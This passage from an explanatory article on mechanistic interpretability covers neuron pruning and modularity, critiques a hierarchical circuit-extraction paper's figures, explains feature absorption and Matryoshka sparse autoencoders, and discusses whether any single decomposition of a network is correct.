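penalty = Σ over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

This retraining pushes whole neurons towards zero. Afterwards, the second skill could not be recovered at any level of pruning, and the first needed fewer neurons. But the retraining produced this tidier structure, so it isn't evidence about how the original network was organised.

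Michaud and colleagues removed MLP neurons with low attribution scores on Python code from the language model Llama-3.2-1B. After a moderate amount of retraining, the pruned model did no better than one with neurons removed at random. This suggests that the model has no clear division between Python neurons and other neurons, but retraining may also have erased a difference that existed at first. They used a simple pruning method and did not measure what the pruned language models could still do outside Python.

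Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, report a more favourable result for some classifiers. They split a classifier into smaller models for different classes and set three conditions:

- The combined models must almost always agree with the original on inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the answer.
- Any two of the models may overlap only up to a set limit.
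- Each model must be smaller than the original by a set amount.

The focus is on the boundaries because two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but disagree on difficult cases. Language transformers largely met the conditions, while vision models often failed them. A successful split shows that a small part of the network is enough for each class, but not that every part belongs to a single class, because the conditions allow some overlap and a part that two models need appears in both.

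### A hierarchical method for attribution graphs

In *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) use nested groups to search for circuits in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They train transcoders, build an attribution graph from the transcoders' features, and repeatedly merge connected features into larger supernodes. A second neural network predicts which supernodes contain the circuit, and the researchers then search the features inside those supernodes.

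The method assumes that attribution graphs are hierarchical. Uddin and colleagues don't test this assumption, and clustering would produce supernodes even if a graph had no hierarchy. They name widespread feature reuse as one of the main obstacles to finding circuits, but their method assigns each feature to only one supernode at each level.

Their own results suggest that the hierarchy improves the circuits only slightly. Without it, the circuit preserved 89% of the model's accuracy on modular arithmetic, down from 91%, and 81% on factual questions, down from 85%. The hierarchy's main advantage should be speed. The table lists a time of 0.3× for the version without the hierarchy, which supports this only if the number means speed. If it means running time, the hierarchy makes the method slower.

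The reported modularity is also hard to reconcile with a clean hierarchy. Uddin and colleagues define modularity as the ratio of link strength within modules to link strength between them, and report values of 0.55 to 0.78 for natural-language tasks. If that definition is right, 56 to 65% of the total link strength runs between modules, whereas in a nearly decomposable system most of it would run within them.

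Other figures need clarification before anyone relies on them:

- The paper lists an exhaustive search on GPT-2 Small that took four hours. Testing every subset of just 50 features in that time would require about 78 billion tests per second.
- The abstract gives a range of 0.38 to 0.82 for the similarity of circuits in different models, but the conclusion gives 52 to 82%.
- The abstract attaches an uncertainty of 2.3% to the main result, but the conclusion leaves confidence intervals across runs to future work.

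The method also omits attention circuits, which matter for tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to, and its transcoders leave 15 to 20% of the variance unexplained. At most, the results suggest that a hierarchy can help narrow a search, and they aren't evidence that the circuits themselves form a tree.

### Parent and child features

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer more natural hierarchies, because some features are special cases of others. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a parent feature, such as "animal", into children, such as "dog" and "cat". Splitting would produce a simple tree if the parent stayed in the dictionary and was active whenever any of its children were.

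Often the parent develops gaps instead. In feature absorption, a child takes over the parent's role on its own examples and the parent stays silent there, so an "animal" feature might respond to every animal except dogs. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents a cat by a direction p, for "animal", and a dog by p + d, where d means "dog" and is perpendicular to p. Both directions have length 1. A dictionary with two features can represent these inputs perfectly in two ways:

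| Dictionary | Active on a cat | Active on a dog | Penalty on a dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | p | p and d | 2λ |
| Absorbed | p | (p + d)/√2 | 1.41λ |

In the absorbed version, the parent's encoder can use the direction p − d, which gives 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. Training favors this version for the same reason it favored an extra feature for A and B together in the earlier example. But absorption doesn't need a larger dictionary, because every dog is an animal.

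Absorption makes nested concepts look separate. All dogs are animals, but the learned features for dogs and for animals are never active together. A task about cats and a task about dogs would then seem to share no features.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are a way to discourage this. The features have a fixed order, and training requires the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on:

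loss = Σₖ ‖x − x̂ₖ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from the first mₖ features. Suppose the smallest set contains only the "animal" feature. If that feature is active on dogs, the smallest set misses only d, for a squared error of 1. If it is inactive on dogs, the set misses p + d, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error for each dog and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ, so it now lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7.

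The early features may still not match the model's own categories. The best single direction for reconstructing both cats and dogs leans away from the direction they share and towards d, the direction specific to dogs. It leans by about 6 degrees if dogs make up 10% of the examples, and 32 degrees if they make up half. A frequent child feature can therefore distort its parent without absorbing it.

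A Matryoshka autoencoder puts general features before specific ones, but a specific feature can occur with several general ones, so this order doesn't make the features a tree either. For example, "robot dog" is a special case of both "robot" and "dog", and neither of those contains the other.

Alexander used a similar example to show why people prefer trees. Asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, some people group them into fruit and balls, and others into small round things and large oval ones. Each grouping is a tree, but the two combined are not. A hierarchy of features can include both groupings only if a feature can have several parents. Otherwise the designer has to choose one grouping, and that choice may reflect the designer's preference more than the model.

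### Whether one decomposition is correct

These choices may not have a single right answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption of "the One True Decomposition". Researchers usually treat feature splitting as a defect because they expect one correct set of features. The paper argues that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without regarding one level as the real one. Different divisions of a network could likewise suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalises.

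Williams and colleagues' biological examples are mostly mechanisms inside larger mechanisms, and a tree can represent several levels of that kind. The fruit and the balls are harder to fit into a tree because the two groupings divide the same objects at the same level in conflicting ways. Williams and colleagues allow for this too, since they also defend combining models that cut across one another.

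But the freedom to choose a decomposition has limits. Williams and colleagues themselves want to judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For instance, a researcher who finds a neuron that responds selectively should check whether the rest of the population can still perform the computation without it.

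In the toy network, a decomposition can predict how removing each of the five components affects each of the two tasks, which makes ten predictions. The overlapping circuits {a, b, s} and {c, d, s} get all ten right. Assigning s only to task 1 gets nine right, because it wrongly predicts that removing s leaves task 2 intact. Both decompositions correctly identify the components task 1 needs, but someone who used the second to disable task 1 by removing its whole group would unexpectedly disable task 2 as well.
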